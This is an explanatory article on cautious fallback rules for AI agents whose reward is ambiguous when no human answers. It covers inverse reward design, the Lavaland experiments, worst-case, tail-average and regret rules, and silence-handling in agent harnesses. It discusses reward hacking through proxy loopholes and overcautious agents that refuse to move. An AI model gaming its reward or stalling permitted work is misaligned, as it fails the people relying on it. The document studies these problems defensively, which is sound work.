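# Cautious fallback behavior when an agent's reward is ambiguous and no human can answer

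## What does an agent do when it is unsure of the goal and nobody answers?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a delivery robot, a driverless car, or a language-model program that books flights or edits code. People convey the goal through instructions, demonstrations and ratings, but these don't cover every case. Eventually the agent meets a situation in which two reasonable interpretations of its goal call for different actions. It can ask someone which is right, but if no reply arrives in time, it needs a fallback rule for what to do while the goal is still unclear.

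Choosing a safe fallback is harder when an agent is unsure of its goal than when a machine fails. A lift that loses power clamps its brakes, because a lift is clearly safer stationary. For an agent unsure of its goal, stopping has a downside too, and the agent may not know how large it is.

### Why the evidence about a goal runs out

Much of the theory represents a goal as a reward function, a rule that scores states or outcomes, and the agent tries to get the highest score it can. A policy specifies an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. In the standard model, the Markov decision process, each action leads to a new state with some probability and earns a reward. The return is the sum of these rewards over time, R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …, where Rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. An optimal policy has the highest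 expected return.

A designer can write an agent's reward function by hand, or a program can learn it from demonstrations or from people's choices between pairs of behaviors. Either way, the agent ends up with a proxy reward, which may differ from what people want. More data will not always remove the difference. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) analyzes how much each kind of data can reveal about the reward function, and shows that several reward functions often fit equally well even when the data are unlimited.

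Some of this ambiguity is harmless. For any function Φ of the state, adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where γ is the discount factor, leaves the best policies unchanged. The additions cancel along the path, except for an amount that depends only on the starting state. Other ambiguity is harmless only while the agent stays in its training environment. A reward function can assign any value to a move that is impossible there, and no behavior in that environment will reveal the difference. This becomes a problem when the agent enters an environment where the move is possible.

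*Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) gives the example of a robot that learns to bake a cake in one kitchen. If the robot will only ever work there, two reward functions that produce the same baking are interchangeable. In a kitchen with new options, the two may lead to different behavior. The best-known illustration of this problem is in *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), where a robot's designer assigned rewards to grass and dirt but didn't think of lava.

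Better data does not reliably prevent a learned reward from failing in new situations. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) describes reward functions trained directly on the true scores, using an expert's runs through simple grid mazes and Atari games. True scores are less noisy and biased than human feedback, but the learned reward still often relied on some accidental feature of the training scenes and would have failed once the scenes changed. In one maze, a second goal block distorted the learned scores, and the resulting policy stayed good only by luck. Robots that learn from people run the same risk. According to *GIFT* (2026), a reward learned in one set of states may assign arbitrary or misleading values to states outside it.

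After learning, an agent has a plausible set of reward functions, those that still fit the evidence, often with a probability for each. The reward is ambiguous when different functions in the set make different actions best.

### The blue floor covering

Suppose a delivery robot has learned its reward in corridors with tile and carpet, then comes to a stretch of blue floor covering unlike anything in its training. The covering may be ordinary flooring, a mat that the wheels would soil a little, or something they would ruin, such as a coating that has not set. The robot can cross, take a longer route around it, or stay where it is. The scores below are invented for illustration.

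| Action | Covering is ordinary (probability 0.7) | Mildly bad to cross (0.2) | Ruinous to cross (0.1) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short way, across | 10 | 6 | −40 | 4.2 |
| Long way, around | 4 | 3 | −1 | 3.3 |
| Stay put | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The expected score of an option is the sum of its entries, each weighted by its probability. For the short way, that is 0.7 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 + 0.1 × (−40) = 4.2, so an agent that maximizes the expected score crosses. The zeros in the bottom row are a convention. Reward functions have no natural zero, so comparing scores across columns requires a reference option that scores zero in every column, which here is staying put.

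Only some of the disagreements in the table matter. Each route's score differs between the ordinary and mildly bad columns, but the short way scores highest in both, so a robot that could rule out the ruinous column would have no need to ask. Skalse and colleagues show that ambiguity does no harm when all the compatible rewards lead to the same outcome. Ambiguity matters here because of the ruinous column, which has a probability of one in ten and in which staying put scores highest and crossing comes last by a wide margin.

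### Doubt about the result and doubt about whether anyone wants it

The robot could also be unsure whether its wheels will grip the covering. That is uncertainty about what the action will do, and a better camera or a cautious test with one wheel might resolve it. But a camera can't show whether the building's owner minds wheel marks, so an agent may predict the marks perfectly and still not know how to score them.

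Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition*, give this distinction a formal shape for systems that answer questions. They split the expected error of an answer into three parts:

expected error = specification uncertainty + model error + residual chance

Specification uncertainty is how much the best achievable error would fall, on average, if the user's intent were known. Model error is how much the model's error exceeds that of the best possible prediction from the same input. Residual chance is the error that remains when the intent is known and the model is perfect. Suppose a user asks, "Who won the race?" If the model knows every result but not which race the user means, all of the uncertainty is specification uncertainty. If the race is clear but the model never learned the result, the problem is model error. If the race is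 tomorrow, some of the uncertainty is residual chance, which no clarification can remove. The respective remedies are to ask the user, improve the model, and abstain, which means withholding the answer or action for lack of grounds.

The split can be measured, but only roughly. In one test, Vashurin and colleagues used 1,000 pairs of questions, each with an intact question and a damaged version that was missing information. With a small model from Google's Gemma family, a randomly chosen damaged question received a higher specification score than a randomly chosen intact one 78 percent of the time. The figures for the other two components were 54 and 52 percent, close to the 50 percent expected by chance. On a separate set of naturally ambiguous questions, the figure for the specification score fell to 66 percent. An agent with a detector of that quality will often fail to notice that it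 needs to ask for clarification.

A single confidence score works less well than two separate scores, because it combines difficulties that call for different behavior. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) gives the example of a shopping agent told to find a shirt. Low confidence might mean that many shirts look alike, in which case the agent should choose carefully, or that the user never named a size, in which case it should ask. Matsnev had language models report two scores at every step, one for confidence in the action and one for how incomplete the request seemed, and had the agent ask whenever the incompleteness score passed a threshold. Half the test tasks lacked a needed detail. In a simulated household, the two-score method did 73 percent better than a single confidence score on a combined measure of asking when necessary and not asking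 otherwise, averaged over five models.

### Why agents ask

If a human told the robot which column of the table is true before it moved, it would cross in the first two cases and stay put in the third, for an expected score of 0.7 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 + 0.1 × 0 = 8.2. Without an answer, the best it can expect is 4.2, so a free and immediate answer is worth 4 points.

An agent that gets no answer may settle on something nobody asked for. Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe an assistant that must book a flight for its owner, Alice. She has said she wants the shortest flight, but her past choices favor cheap ones. The options are $1 for nine hours, $2 for five hours, $6 for two hours and $9 for one hour. The assistant would choose the $9 flight under a reward based on her words and the $1 flight under one based on her habits. If it gives the two rewards equal weight and maximizes the expected score,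 it chooses the $2 flight, which is neither the shortest nor the cheapest. Alice might be content with this compromise, but the assistant should check with her before booking.

The kind of question an agent asks also matters. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), a set of test scenarios for agents that act on a user's behalf, separates requests for a missing fact, such as which of two files with the same name the user means, from requests for permission, such as whether the agent may permanently delete a file. An agent can know every fact and still lack permission. In those tests, a bare "yes" resolved simple permission questions 97.5 percent of the time but was far less reliable when a question mixed permission with a missing fact. The delivery robot would do better to ask "May I drive over the blue covering?" than to send a photograph and ask what it shows.

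Agents in commercial use already ask questions routinely. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) drew on about 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. The agent stopped for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. When it stopped on its own, the most common reason was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35 percent), while 13 percent of stops were to clarify a vague request and 11 percent were to seek approval. Anthropic cautions that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments. The figures are also limited as evidence about fallbacks, because the sessions were interactive and a person was usually there to answer.

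### Four kinds of silence

An agent's mentor is the person or trusted policy it can consult or hand control to. Researchers on human–agent systems have long treated the mentor's absence as part of the problem. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, list the agent's choices as acting, asking, waiting, interrupting, refusing and transferring control, and want agents to allow for slow replies and for actions already under way. An agent can't tell from silence alone why nobody answered, though the usefulness of waiting depends on the reason.

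**The reply is late.** Someone has the question and will answer it later. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) describes two coding agents waiting for the same person. One needs to know which time zone defines a business day, and the other needs to know whether a customer may combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. In the paper's model, the person has a fixed chance of being available in each period, and a question stays open until the person answers it or the agent finds the answer itself. Meanwhile, the agent can continue any work that does not depend on the reply. Delays grow when many machines ask at once, as driverless taxis did during a San Francisco blackout in December 2025.

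**The channel is down.** The robot has lost its network, or the program that carries its questions has crashed. Waiting achieves nothing until the link returns, and a person who sees trouble coming cannot send an order to stop. Software can make this silence look like an answer. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) describes one such failure in a harness, the program that turns a language model's text into actions. If the harness shuts down with a request still open, it returns "cancel" as it exits, and the agent treats that as a refusal.

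**Nobody is on duty.** If the robot works at night while its operators are off, the agent can know from a schedule that no reply will come before morning. Joshi observes that scheduled jobs often start with no one present, and that their requests for approval then wait forever. Under the proposed rule, such a job would immediately refuse any action that needs a person's approval and report that nobody was there. Joshi classes this rule as believed, not fully tested. Other designers let the agent keep working within limits. The system in *GenericAgent* (2026) began an unsupervised session once its user had been away for 30 minutes. Its policy allowed inspection, reports, new tools and reversible local maintenance, but not payments, outside publication or destructive changes.

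**The message went unread.** The agent's request arrived but is buried under other messages. A reminder or a different channel may help, though neither would if nobody were there to answer. Joshi warns that if a harness keeps only one slot for the current request, a person's "yes" can be applied to a request that person never saw. Giving each request its own identifier prevents this.

With a delivery receipt, a duty roster or a regular signal that the link is alive, the robot could tell some of these cases apart, but it still wouldn't know what the owner thinks of the covering. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each reward after a silence is proportional to its earlier probability times the chance of silence if that reward were true. When the operator is asleep, silence is certain under every reward in the table, so the probabilities stay at 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The robot therefore has no reason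 to take silence as consent and rule out the ruinous case, or to take it as refusal. Silence does carry information if a supervisor is known to be watching. If that supervisor would call out in nine of ten ruinous cases and never otherwise, silence would lower the probability of ruin from 10 percent to about 1 percent. But that inference requires an attentive person and a working link, and the robot can't be sure it has either.

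In practice, a program can record silence as refusal. In *What Happens When Nobody Approves the Agent?*, the developer who blogs as El Bruno (2026) states the principle that "Silence is not consent" and supplies sample code. The program asks for approval up to five times, waiting five seconds each time, and then records a denial that holds for the rest of the task. This is a sound safeguard because nothing happens without approval, but it is a false record of what the person wants, and an agent that learned from it would infer a refusal that nobody gave. Joshi objects that such a timeout "answers for the person". Four of five harnesses examined on this point instead wait without any limit, which stalls the work. A better record would show that the action did not take place and that nobody had refused it.

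### Three fallback rules and their rival

Once the agent stops expecting a reply, it must still choose what to do, and doing nothing is one of its options. Three cautious rules for making this choice have received most of the attention.

- Worst-case planning, also called maximin: choose the plan whose lowest score over the plausible set is highest.
- Avoidance of the unfamiliar: keep away from situations that the reward never judged in training.
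- Inaction or reversibility: do nothing, or take only actions after which the earlier state can be restored at acceptable cost.

The alternative to all of them is to act on the expected score. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this amounts to averaging the plausible rewards into one and then planning as if there were no doubt. For the robot, the averaged reward is the last column of the table, which combines the −40 with the other scores to give 4.2. The rule still has a strong case, because if the probabilities are right and the robot makes many such deliveries, no other choice in the table will earn more on average. The long way earns 0.9 points less per trip, and staying put earns 4.2 less.

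## How does an agent plan against the worst plausible reward?

Worst-case planning ignores how likely each reward is, so even a one-in-ten chance of ruin can keep the delivery robot off the blue covering. To plan this way, the agent needs a set of plausible rewards that includes the ruinous case, even if the designer never thought of it, and a way to turn that set into a plan.

Worst-case planning is much older than its use on ambiguous rewards. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) traces it to a 1973 paper in which the agent was unsure what its actions would do. In 2017, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues applied it to rewards that a designer had written with only some situations in mind. They called the method inverse reward design.

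### Treating the written reward as evidence

In inverse reward design, the agent treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted, rather than as its goal, and interprets that evidence in light of the environment the designer had in mind. The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behavior in the training environment. They may make mistakes, but large ones that would have shown up in training are unlikely.

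The method describes each route by its features, which are measurable properties such as the number of carpet squares it crosses. If φ(ξ) is the list of feature counts for a route ξ, and w is a list of weights, the route's score is the weighted sum w·φ(ξ). Let w\* be the weights the designer intends and w̃ the weights she writes down. An agent that plans with w̃ in the training environment will produce some average feature counts, φ̃. The observation model gives the chance that she writes w̃:

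P(w̃ | w\*) ∝ exp(β w\*·φ̃)

The number β stands for the designer's skill. At β = 0 she writes rewards at random, and at high values she nearly always writes one that works well in training. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each candidate w:

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

P(w) is the probability of w before the agent saw the written reward, and Z(w) is the sum of the exponential term over all the rewards the designer could have written. Without Z(w), a candidate that gave every route a high score would look probable for that reason alone.

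In an invented example, the delivery robot in the training building can go directly, over two squares of carpet, or take a detour that adds four squares of tile at a cost of 1 point each. The designer could write a reward that ignores carpet, which would send the robot the direct way, or one that subtracts 5 points per carpet square, which would send it around. She writes the second. If she really minds carpet that much, the detour is worth −4 to her and the direct way −10. If she doesn't mind carpet, the detour is still worth −4 but the direct way is worth 0. With β = 0.5, the chance that she would write the carpet penalty is e⁻²/(e⁻² + e⁻⁵), or 95 percent, if she minds carpet, and e⁻²/(e⁻² + e⁰), or 12 percent, if she doesn't. If the robot initially thought both possibilities equally likely, it should now be 89 percent sure that she minds carpet.

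Adding a weight for the blue covering doesn't change the 95 and 12 percent, whether a blue square is worth 100 points or −100. Neither training route crosses the covering, so its weight is multiplied by zero in every exponent. As long as the robot's initial beliefs about the covering don't depend on its beliefs about carpet, it ends up exactly as unsure about the covering as it began. The robot becomes confident about carpet, which the designer had reason to consider, and rightly stays unsure about the covering, which she had no reason to consider.

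Computing Z(w) exactly is impractical because it requires solving a separate planning problem for each reward the designer might have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One sums the term over a random sample of rewards. The other sums over routes instead of rewards, which amounts to inferring the designer's reward as if she had given β demonstrations of the behavior φ̃.

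### One worst reward, or a new one at each step

For planning, the agent draws a finite sample of weights w₁, …, wₙ from these probabilities and uses the sample as its plausible set. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give two versions of the worst-case rule. The first finds a single worst reward for the whole route:

choose the route ξ that maximizes minᵢ wᵢ·φ(ξ)

The second finds the worst reward separately for each state sₜ along the route, then adds up the results:

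choose the route ξ that maximizes Σₜ minᵢ wᵢ·φ(sₜ)

The per-step rule is more conservative because it can combine low values from different sampled rewards. Suppose a route crosses one blue square and one red one. One sampled reward gives −10 for blue and +10 for red, and another gives the reverse. The route totals 0 under both, so its whole-route minimum is 0. The per-step rule uses the minimum for each square, −10, which gives a total of −20. If one of the two sampled rewards is correct, the route cannot total −20 and the extra caution is wasted.

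Even so, the per-step rule proved substantially more robust, and the choice between the two rules mattered more than anything else in a preliminary comparison. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspect that sampling is the reason. The whole-route rule needs one sample that captures the worst case for every type of terrain at once, whereas the per-step rule can take the worst case for each type from a different sample. For example, if an agent draws ten rewards and two types of terrain each have an independent one-in-five chance of being bad in each draw, there is a 34 percent chance that some sample makes both bad, but an 80 percent chance that each is bad in at least one sample. The per-step rule's pessimism therefore makes up for some of what a small sample misses.

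It is also easier to compute. The agent gives each state its lowest sampled reward and then plans as usual. The whole-route rule doesn't break down by state, but it is still manageable because a policy's return is linear in the reward. Grand-Clément writes the return as Σ μ(s,a) r(s,a), where μ(s,a) is the discounted frequency with which the policy takes action a in state s. With K candidate rewards, the task is to

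maximize t, subject to t ≤ Σ μ(s,a) rᵢ(s,a) for i = 1, …, K

over all the frequencies that some policy can produce. This is a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves efficiently.

The best worst-case policy may be partly random. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, an agent chooses repeatedly between two actions, and either only the first earns 1 point or only the second does. An agent that always takes the same action may earn nothing, while one that flips a coin each time can expect half a point per step under either reward, or 5 points in total with a discount factor of 0.9. If the agent could see what it earned, it would know after one step which action earns the point, and its expected total would rise to 9.5. The robot in the corridor can't learn by crossing the covering whether the owner minds.

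The best policy can also depend on where the agent starts. Grand-Clément describes a state in which the agent should avoid a gamble if it is certain to start there, but should take it half the time if it was equally likely to start in another state. The rewards that make the gamble bad also make the other state good, so a good result in one offsets a bad result in the other. An ordinary agent with a known reward never has to plan around such offsets.

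### The choice of zero decides the fallback

Both worst-case rules have a weakness that expected-score planning doesn't have. Reward functions have no natural zero, so their scores can differ by arbitrary constants, and these constants can change which score is lowest. If we add 100 to every entry in the ruinous column of the delivery robot's table, staying put is still best in that column and crossing is still worst. But the lowest scores across the three columns become 6 for the short way, 3 for the long way and 0 for staying put, so a worst-case planner now crosses the covering.

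Dylan Hadfield-Menell recalled in a podcast interview with Filan (2021) that his first attempt at risk-averse planning "totally failed", and that he needed a long time to work out why. The minimum usually depended on arbitrary constants left over from the inference rather than on real differences between the rewards. These constants don't affect the choice of an agent that averages over the rewards, because each one shifts every action's score by the same amount.

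The solution is to subtract a reference point's score from each action's score under each reward. In the robot's original table, the reference point is staying put. The table below gives each action's lowest score for four choices of zero.

| What scores zero | Short way | Long way | Stay put | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staying put | −40 | −1 | 0 | Stay put |
| The long way | −39 | 0 | −4 | Long way |
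| The short way | 0 | −6 | −10 | Short way |
| Log normalizer (explained below) | −40.3 | −6.0 | −10.0 | Long way |

In the first three rows, the robot chooses whichever action the designer set to zero, even when that action is the dangerous one. The reference action always scores zero, so another action can replace it only by scoring above zero under every reward in the set. No action in the robot's table beats another in all three columns. When the rewards disagree this much, worst-case planning selects the designer's reference action. Hadfield-Menell likewise said in the interview that the designer has to specify what the system should do when it doesn't know what to do, because the system can't work that out itself.

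Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points. The first gives the initial state a score of zero, so the robot tends to stay where it is when its reward estimates vary widely. This corresponds to the table's first row.

The second subtracts w·φ̃, the score of the average behavior in training. An unsure robot then tries to cross the same mix of terrain as it would have in training. For the delivery robot, the long route over familiar floor comes closest to that mix, so the table's second row is a fair approximation.

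The third subtracts a log normalizer, c = log Σ exp(w·φ(ξ)), where the sum covers all available routes. If one route scores far above the rest, c is very close to that route's score, so subtracting c gives approximately how far each other route falls short of it. The rule is therefore similar to minimax regret, which picks the action whose largest shortfall from the best available choice is smallest. Under this rule, the robot takes the long way even though no one named that route as the default.

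Training feature counts worked best in tests by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. They attribute this to the similarity between the training and test maps, so the robot could usually find a route much like one from training. They expect the right choice to depend on the situation. If the blue covering stretched from wall to wall and blocked every familiar route, the delivery robot would have nothing from training to imitate, and staying put would be a more sensible zero.

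### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the full method in Lavaland, a grid on which a robot moves in four directions toward a target. The true reward favors reaching the target quickly and penalizes grass and lava. The training map was 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass. The test maps were 66.5 percent dirt, 28.5 percent grass and 5 percent lava. They measured the fraction of runs in which the robot entered lava and compared it with the fraction for a robot that took the written reward literally.

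Two of the four conditions gave the robot convenient features. In one of these, the side-effect condition, the robot had a separate indicator for each type of terrain, including lava, but the designer had set the lava weight without considering lava. The literal robot might drive through the lava. The cautious robot went around it, because every possible lava weight fitted the training behavior equally well.

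The reward-hacking condition modeled a loophole, a way to earn reward without doing what the designer wanted. The robot had two sensors, which always gave matching terrain readings in training. On the test maps, lava registered as the target on one sensor and as grass on the other. A robot that relied on the first sensor would head for the lava. Training gave no reason to trust one sensor over the other, so the cautious robot went to the target that registered as a target on both.

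In the remaining two conditions, the robot had no indicator for lava. It received 50 numbers for each square, drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain. The designer wanted to give +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and had forgotten that lava might exist. In the raw-observation condition, she fitted a linear reward to 1,000 examples of the three familiar terrains. In the classifier condition, a program first labeled each square as dirt, grass or target, and the reward depended on the labels.

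The cautious robot entered lava less often than the literal one in the two conditions with indicators, and the raw-observation results were similar. Every method did much worse with the classifier. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plot the rates as bars without giving the numbers, on a scale marked up to 40 percent for the two conditions with indicators and 80 percent for the two without. They offer two explanations for the weaker classifier results. When a map had several lava squares, the classifier was fairly likely to label at least one of them as the target. The labels also have a nonlinear relationship to the raw numbers, so the agent had to find a linear reward that explained the training behavior and discover its uncertainty about lava at the same time.

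These results show that the method can detect a gap in a written reward, but not that the robot remained useful. A robot that never left its starting square would have scored perfectly, because the measure counted only lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also chose their planning rule and reference point through a preliminary comparison on the same side-effect and reward-hacking setups, so the main results partly reflect settings picked to suit those setups.

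The same approach works with demonstrations in place of a written reward. In *Learning Safe Policies with Expert Guidance* (2018), the agent maximizes its score under the worst reward weights consistent with an expert's behavior. The expert demonstrated on a small map with four types of terrain, and the agent then planned on a 50-by-50 map that included a fifth. Its policy favored the same terrain as the expert's. *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration* (2021) applies a similar method to ground robots, but the method still needs a feature that marks the unknown terrain as new.

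### What the method takes for granted

The plausible set must contain the true reward, or something close to it. The tested version of inverse reward design considers only linear rewards, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that these can easily fail to capture the true one. If the robot represented terrain by its red, green and blue color values, probably no weighted sum of the three would match what the designer wanted. The worst reward in the set could then be much milder than the true reward, and a cautious plan would offer little protection.

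The model of the designer is also simple, treating her errors as independent even though people often repeat a mistake, such as forgetting maintenance costs in every building. The inference requires the agent to solve many planning problems, which is feasible on a small grid but hard in a complex environment.

Another limitation of the worst-case rule is that the robot avoids unfamiliar good things as well as bad ones, so it would walk past a giant pot of gold. In the interview with Filan, Hadfield-Menell accepted that this needs a justification. The experiments assumed that an unknown terrain was as likely to be wonderful as terrible, and on that assumption an agent that maximizes its expected score may reasonably drive through lava. He argued that in reality unexpected catastrophes are more common than windfalls of the same size, and that planning for the worst accounts for this without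 requiring anyone to specify exact probabilities. This defense fails in settings where catastrophes are not the more common surprise.

### Caution between rounds of questions

A robot that can sometimes reach its designer does not have to stay cautious about the same thing forever. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) adds questions to the method. The agent shows a person several candidate rewards, the person picks the one that leads to the best behavior in the training environment, and the agent updates its probabilities. But all the questions concern that environment, so terrain missing from it stays unknown.

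*Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) extended this to deployed agents. The agent collects the environments it encounters into a batch, asks the same question about each, and carries the updated probabilities over to the next batch. It plans cautiously in the meantime. This would suit an agent whose mentor is available only occasionally.

Asking about several environments made the answers more informative. In tests on 12-by-12 grids, the single-environment method came close to the best behavior after about 50 questions but never fully identified the reward. With batches of five environments, the agent identified it after six questions, each requiring five answers. With batches of ten, one question requiring ten answers was enough.

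Liampas also compared ways of being cautious. One was the per-step worst case, over 10 or 100 sampled rewards. The other scored each state by its average reward minus a penalty:

score = average − k × variance

A penalty with k = 1 gave the best balance of reward and certainty, ahead of k = 100 and both worst-case versions. In the delivery robot's table, with staying put as zero, the long way has an average of 3.3 and a variance of 2.2. It scores about 1.1 when k = 1, so the robot takes it, and about −218 when k = 100, so the robot stays put. The effect of k also depends on the units of the reward, because multiplying every reward by 10 multiplies the variance by 100, so a value that works for one robot can keep another from acting.

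In a further test, Liampas introduced new features with each batch. The agent needed about 40 updates to reach the best behavior, compared with at most 30 when all the features were present from the start. When the agent was most uncertain, the variance of its reward was almost half that of an agent that maximized the expected score. Its caution also led to what Liampas calls "blindness to success", meaning that it often passed up routes that were both safe enough and well rewarded, and sometimes hardly left its starting point. In these tests, a program that knew the true reward supplied the answers. A person would find it much harder to compare reward functions, and would have to do so separately for every environment in a batch.

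People can also spend their time correcting the written reward directly. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) has people compare the behavior produced by the written reward with the behavior of a trusted policy, then lowers the reward only where it was too high. This could remove the need for caution in the cases people have reviewed, but it doesn't help with a new case that arises while they are away.

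### Using correlation to define the plausible set

Inverse reward design needs a model of how designers write rewards, but the method in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) does not. It starts from some existing behavior, called the reference policy. It counts a reward function as plausible if it has a given correlation r with the proxy in the situations that the reference policy visits. The agent then looks for the policy with the highest guaranteed score across all plausible reward functions.

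They first rescale all the rewards so that each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy. This fixes the arbitrary constants, and it makes the reference policy the zero point. If E is a new policy's average proxy reward on this scale, its guaranteed score is

r·E − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − E²)

The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how differently the two policies distribute their time over states and actions, and is zero when they behave alike. It is infinite if the new policy does something the reference policy never does, because nothing then limits how bad the true reward might be.

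Suppose a new policy has E = 1 and χ² = 2. With a correlation of 0.9, its guaranteed score is 0.9 − 0.44 × 1 = 0.46, so the agent should adopt it. With a correlation of 0.4, the guarantee falls to 0.4 − 0.92 × 1 = −0.52, so the agent should keep the reference policy, which scores zero. As in the robot's table, the agent falls back on the reference policy unless another policy beats it under every reward in the set.

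Liu and colleagues tested the method in five settings, including simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy and glucose monitoring. It achieved higher worst-case scores than an earlier method that penalizes departures from the reference policy, and competitive true rewards. The true rewards are more informative, since the method was trained directly to maximize the worst-case score. The worst-case scores also exclude any runs that entered situations the reference policy never visited. Liu and colleagues report separately how often policies entered such situations, and found that a poorly trained estimate of χ² was one reason the earlier method's policies entered them.

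A set this broad can make an agent too cautious, so the researchers also tried a narrower set of only weighted sums of known features. The agent trained on it did best when the worst case was limited to those features. Its advantage shrank when the true reward included features missing from training, as in the pandemic simulation, where the proxy left out political costs. The broader method's performance dropped only slightly.

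Both versions depend on r, which nobody can measure without knowing the true reward. Liu and colleagues tried several values of r in each setting and kept the one with the best worst-case score. The values they kept ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose monitoring. They say there is no principled way to choose r yet.

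## Is the worst case the right thing to guard against?

If staying put scores zero, worst-case planning leaves the delivery robot in the corridor, because taking the long way around would lose 1 point if the covering is ruinous to cross. That is only a small loss, and the same route would gain 3 or 4 points otherwise. Two other cautious rules send the robot around. One uses the average over the worst cases, and the other limits how far the robot can fall short of the best choice.

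### Four rules applied to one corridor

Let sᵢ(a) be the score of action a under reward i, and pᵢ the probability of that reward. Expected-score planning maximizes Σ pᵢ sᵢ(a), and worst-case planning maximizes minᵢ sᵢ(a).

The tail average, known in finance as conditional value at risk or CVaR, is the mean score over the worst given share of cases. Take the worst 20 percent. For the short way, the ruinous case fills half of that share and the mildly bad case fills the other half, so the tail average is 0.5 × (−40) + 0.5 × 6 = −17. For any share q, the formula is

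max over σ of [σ − (1/q) Σ pᵢ max(0, σ − sᵢ(a))]

The best σ is the score at the upper edge of the tail. For the short way, that score is 6, so the result is again 6 − 5 × 0.1 × 46 = −17.

Regret is how much worse a choice is than the best choice under the same reward. Minimax regret chooses the action with the lowest

maxᵢ [maxᵦ sᵢ(b) − sᵢ(a)]

where b ranges over all the available actions. If the covering is ordinary, a robot that goes around scores 4 when it could have scored 10, so its regret is 6. Its regrets in the other two columns are 3 and 1, so its largest regret is 6.

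| Rule | Short way | Long way | Stay put | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected score | 4.2 | 3.3 | 0 | Short way |
| Lowest score | −40 | −1 | 0 | Stay put |
| Average of the worst 20 percent | −17 | 1 | 0 | Long way |
| Largest regret (lower is better) | 40 | 6 | 10 | Long way |

### The case for trusting the probabilities

An agent that maximizes its expected score can be careful without a special rule for caution. If we vary the probability of ruin and keep the other two cases in the same proportion to each other, the robot crosses only when ruin is less than 12 percent likely, goes around between 12 and 79 percent, and stays put above that. If its probabilities are well calibrated, so that things it considers 10 percent likely happen about 10 percent of the time, it already gives ruin the right weight.

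The economist John Harsanyi's main objection to worst-case planning was that it ignores probability. *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (Harsanyi, 1975) reviews John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*, which asks what rules people would choose for their society if they did not know their own place in it. Rawls argued that they would use maximin, which means choosing the option with the best worst outcome. Harsanyi replied that anyone who followed maximin consistently could never cross a street, because a car might hit them. In his main counterexample, a person in New York has two job offers, a dull and badly paid one at home and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight. The worst outcome of taking the Chicago job is death in a plane crash, so maximin requires the dull job, however unlikely a crash is and however good the Chicago job is.

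Harsanyi accepted that maximin sometimes leads to reasonable decisions, but argued that it does so only when it picks a policy whose expected score is about as high as the best available. In the corridor, maximin picks staying put, which has an expected score of 0, while crossing has 4.2.

### When the probabilities are guesses

The weak point in this argument is the figure of 10 percent. Since training never involved the covering, the figure is whatever the designer assumed at the start. If the true chance of ruin is 20 percent, crossing has an expected score of −0.7 and going around has 2.8. The robot's decision changes at 12 percent, and nobody can reliably tell a 10 percent chance from a 13 percent chance for a material the robot has never encountered. Probabilities over rewards are least reliable when an agent encounters something new, which is also when it most needs them.

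Rawls defended maximin on similar grounds, arguing that the people in his thought experiment have no basis for estimating probabilities. *Sharp Causal Bounds for Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2026) makes a similar argument about choosing a course of medical treatment from observational data. Its method finds which treatment effects are consistent with the data, without further assumptions. Assigning them subjective probabilities would bring back the kind of assumption the method was built to avoid, so the paper uses the worst case. The worst case also has a practical advantage over minimax regret, because a planner can compute it one step at a time if the worst possibility can differ independently for each state and action. Minimax regret can't be computed this way even under that condition.

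This defense is convincing when the agent knows nothing about the probabilities, but worst-case planning also discards what the agent does know. In an example from *Robust Control under Stationary Ambiguity* (2026), an investor is unsure of an asset's average return. Under the worst-case rule, she never invests, even if she believes a gain is more likely than a loss. *Learning Against Nature* (2026) describes a decision-maker who is unsure how some data were generated. In the worst case the data contain no information, so a worst-case planner ignores them.

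A less drastic response to unreliable probabilities is to use a range of them. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed in 1989 that a decision-maker should consider a set of probability distributions and choose the action whose lowest expected score over that set is highest. If the robot thinks the chance of ruin is between 5 and 20 percent, the lowest expected scores are −0.7 for the short way, 2.8 for the long way and 0 for staying put, so it takes the long way. If it could narrow the range to between 0 and 0.1 percent, it would take the short way. This largely meets Harsanyi's objection, because a very unlikely disaster no longer determines the choice by itself.

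### Averaging over the worst cases

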